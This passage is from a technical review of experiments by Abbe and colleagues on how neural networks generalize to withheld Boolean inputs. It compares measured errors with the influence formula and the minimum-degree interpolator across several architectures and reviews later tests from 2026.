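| Minimum | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.062 ± 0.004 | 0.068 ± 0.006 | 0.118 ± 0.016 |
| Parity | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.206 ± 0.004 | 0.198 ± 0.015 | 0.329 ± 0.017 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.09375 | 0.099 ± 0.004 | 0.095 ± 0.001 | 0.194 ± 0.022 |
| Majority | 4 | 0.046875 | 0.051 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.094 ± 0.019 |

Every MLP and transformer error is within 10% of the influence. The errors are clearly different from the error near 0 that a network would have if it had learned the target, and from the 0.25 it would have if it fitted the seen half and output 0 on U (0.156 for majority with width 4, where ties have the label 0).

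However, seven of the eight MLP and transformer errors are above the influence, and for the MLP on parity the gap is several times the confidence interval's margin. Imperfect fitting could explain a gap of this size, since small errors on the seen strings can have a larger effect on U. With an influence of 0.1875 and a mean squared error of 0.01 on the seen half, a network that ignores the frozen bit can have a half-squared full-cube error as high as 0.236. The MLP's error of 0.206 is therefore consistent with a network that ignores the frozen bit and fits the seen strings slightly imperfectly.

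The Mixer's errors are 1.75 to 2.1 times the influence. On parity, imperfect fitting alone could explain the error only if the mean squared error on the seen half were at least 0.064, well above the level at which training usually stopped. The Mixer more likely used the frozen bit, as it did in the coefficient traces. Its parity error of 0.329 is higher than the 0.25 that a function would get by outputting 0 on U, so whatever use it made of the frozen bit did not help on average.

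Another series used three pointer bits, cyclic windows and Adam, and varied the window width for majority and parity. The errors of all three architectures followed the influence closely, so the Mixer's offset is not a fixed property of the architecture. Some of the parity results are hard to interpret because at width 4 the MLP and the Mixer did not fully learn the frozen function and still had losses of 0.05 to 0.10 on the seen region.

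The preference for low degree appeared with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that it does not depend on one optimizer. Removing momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made no noticeable difference.

### Targets without a pointer

Pointer Value Retrieval applies the same rule to every window, and a network might exploit this regularity. Abbe and colleagues (2022) therefore tested two targets without this regularity, averaging 20 runs for each frozen coordinate.

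**The weighted sum of pairs** is x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₃x₄ + … + 10x₁₀x₁₁. Every bit except the first and last appears in two monomials, so the influence of x₁₀, for example, is 9² + 10² = 181, while the influence of x₁ is 1. The MLP and the transformer again had errors close to the influence across the eleven coordinates, and the Mixer's errors followed the trend with an offset.

**The staircase** is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, up to the product of all 14 bits. Bit k appears in 15 − k monomials, each with coefficient 1, so its influence is 15 − k. On this target, only the MLP's error stayed very close to the influence. The Mixer's error was offset from it, and now the transformer's was too.

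The staircase target with x₈ frozen contains both x₁x₂⋯x₇ and x₁x₂⋯x₈, which have equal values in training. A network that ignores x₈ has to give the shorter product a coefficient of 2 and the longer one a coefficient of 0. The learned coefficients show that all three architectures generally learned lower-degree monomials faster. This preference was stronger in the MLP than in the other two, which is consistent with their errors.

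So how closely the transformer's error matches the influence depends on the target. The match was close on the pointer tasks and on the sum of pairs, whose monomials all have degree 2, but less close on a target with monomials of every degree from 1 to 14.

### Linear networks as a check

Linear models provide a useful check because the influence formula fails for the simplest of them in a predictable way. From small initial weights, linear regression splits the sum of the constant a and the frozen bit's coefficient b equally between the two. Abbe and colleagues (2022) prove that the expected half-squared full-cube error is then approximately

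(a − b)²/4,

which equals the influence b² when a + b = 0, but generally differs from it otherwise.

Their test target was 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … − 11x₁₀ + 12x₁₁, for which the two predictions are far apart:

| Frozen bit | Coefficient b | Linear regression, (1 − b)²/4 | Influence, b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| x₂ | −3 | 4 | 9 |
| x₁₀ | −11 | 36 | 121 |
| x₁₁ | 12 | 30.25 | 144 |

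The researchers trained fully connected linear networks with hidden layers of 256 units until the loss fell below 10⁻⁸, so fitting error was negligible. As they added layers, the measured errors moved from the regression values towards the influence. They saw the same change when they kept three layers and reduced the initial weights.

All these networks could represent the same linear functions and were trained on the same data. The influence accurately predicted their error only when depth or small initial weights led training to a function that did not use the frozen bit. For these targets, not using the bit also increased the error on the full cube.

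### Coefficients learned on other withheld regions

The main experiments in Abbe and colleagues (2024) used the targets f₁, f₂ and f₃ from the previous section. The influence formula does not apply to the regions withheld for these targets, so the experiments test the minimum-degree rule behind the formula.

For each target, the researchers generated every seen string, which gave 16,384 strings for f₁, 24,576 for f₂ and 28,672 for f₃. During training they computed the coefficients of the learned function, which requires the network's outputs on U but none of the withheld labels. They trained until the loss was below 0.01 and averaged over ten runs.

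The transformer was encoder-only, so every input position could exchange information with every other. The random features model had 8,192 ReLU features. The other two models were the four-layer MLP from 2022 and a two-layer "mean-field" network with 65,536 hidden units. A mean-field network averages the outputs of its units, and its first layer changes substantially during training, unlike a random features model's.

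| Model | Function learned on f₁, f₂ and f₃ |
|---|---|
| Encoder-only transformer | Very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on all three |
| Random features | Very close on all three, with slightly more weight on the replaceable monomials |
| MLP | Closer to the interpolator than to the target, but with part of the weight on the higher-degree monomials |
| Mean-field network | Also a mixture, with part of the weight on the higher-degree monomials |

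For f₂, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and a mixture with the target has the form

αx₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The papers call α the leakage. On U, the mixture's squared error is 16(1 − α)², compared with 16 for the interpolator. α stayed below 0.5 at every learning rate (the size of the training steps) tested for the MLP, so the mixture's error stayed above 4, and even the leakiest MLP was far from the correct value on the missing pattern.

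For f₃, the transformer's error without the symmetry penalty is 8.14 ± 0.9, close to the interpolator's 8, so here the error is consistent with the coefficients.

The random features result does not extend to every target. These three targets require only replacements that ReLU features favour, and the rule failed for ReLU on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, where the model had to replace a degree-4 monomial with a degree-3 one.

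### More input bits and longer products

With 40 bits, there are too many seen strings to generate them all, so Abbe and colleagues (2024) trained on f₂ using 32,768 random strings from the seen region. Leakage was lower than with 15 bits in the random features model, as the theorem for large d predicts, but about the same in the other three models. Adding irrelevant inputs therefore does not necessarily bring an MLP closer to the minimum-degree interpolator.

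The same four models were also trained on the three-bit majority vote with 40 inputs, with one combination of votes from voters 1 and 2 missing from the training data. The random features model learned the minimum-degree interpolator, and the transformer came close, with small leakage. The MLP and the mean-field network had larger leakage.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained an MLP on the product of all 15 bits, using only strings with at most r entries of −1. They tried r between 6 and 10, and also trained on the whole cube. As r decreased, the learned function had less weight on the full product and more on low-degree monomials. This is the expected direction, but the exact rule would leave no weight on the full product for any r below 15, so the gradual decline means that the MLP followed the rule only partly.

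The 2024 paper also includes a few tests with one frozen bit. For the product of two bits among 16 inputs, its encoder-only transformer had negligible leakage wherever the two bits were placed, meaning that it put almost no weight on the monomial that contains the frozen bit. The frozen bit has influence 1, so the GOTU error must have been close to 4. Leakage was substantial in some transformers in which each position receives information only from earlier positions.

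### How far the evidence extends

The targets in the influence experiments include majority, parity, minimum, a sum of pairs and a staircase, with influences from less than 0.05 to 181. But the inputs have only 11 to 20 bits. In the 11-bit task, the seen half contains 1,024 strings, few enough for a network to train on each one many times.

The influence formula also covers frozen pointer bits, but the researchers never froze one. Freezing one would remove half of the windows from the training data, because the pointer could then select only half of the positions. A network that ignored the frozen bit would apply the wrong window to many strings in U. The researchers did freeze every coordinate in the tests on the sum of pairs and the staircase, but none of those coordinates acts as a pointer.

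The networks were also small. By a rough count from the layer sizes, the MLP has about one million weights and the transformer several million. All the experiments for the 2022 paper took about 250 hours on GPUs, and those for the 2024 paper about 90 hours, not counting the choice of training settings. Each network learned a single task, starting from random weights, with fixed-length inputs, error-free labels and squared loss. The results are weak evidence about networks that have learned other tasks beforehand or that receive inputs of different lengths.

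The 2022 table has confidence intervals, which show that the average errors are fairly precise. Most of the coefficient plots in the 2024 paper leave out intervals for readability and show only averages over ten runs. These averages can hide differences between runs, particularly for the MLP and the mean-field network, whose average coefficients lie between the values for the two competing functions.

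### Tests from 2026

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no repetition of the influence comparison, no larger-scale version and no test of the formula on a pretrained language model. In the closest work with pretrained models, cited by Abbe and colleagues (2024), Anil and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned large language models on parity and examined whether they could handle longer inputs, but did not compare errors with an influence.

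Ma and colleagues provide a partial independent check of the minimum-degree rule. Besides the two-bit product and the cyclic sum, they tested a three-bit majority and the ThreeSym task. On the three-bit majority, their default transformer labelled all the seen strings correctly and an average of 60.11% of the unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 22.30 percentage points over five runs. The minimum-degree interpolator has the right sign on 50% of the unseen strings. The transformer's average is compatible with 50%, but the wide spread means individual runs may have learned quite different functions.

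ThreeSym appears to be the task with f₁. On it, the same transformer fitted the seen strings almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.00033, and had an unseen loss of 14.98 ± 0.26. If the loss is plain squared error, the unseen loss is 22% below the interpolator's 19.25, which would suggest a larger departure from the rule than the 2024 transformers showed on the same target.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about withheld patterns in a different setting. It trains a two-layer transformer on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row of 101 takes its next value from its neighbourhood. Methods that predict withheld patterns by interpolating between seen inputs scored 0%, while separate classifiers recovered the correct outputs for those patterns from the transformer's internal states with 94% to 100% accuracy.

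In some versions of this training, the network's predictions feed into later time steps, where the loss includes only the visible cells. A wrong output for a withheld pattern can therefore cause an error at a visible cell a step later, which is indirect evidence about the missing label. Training with a frozen bit provides no such evidence, because the target's values on U never affect any training label.
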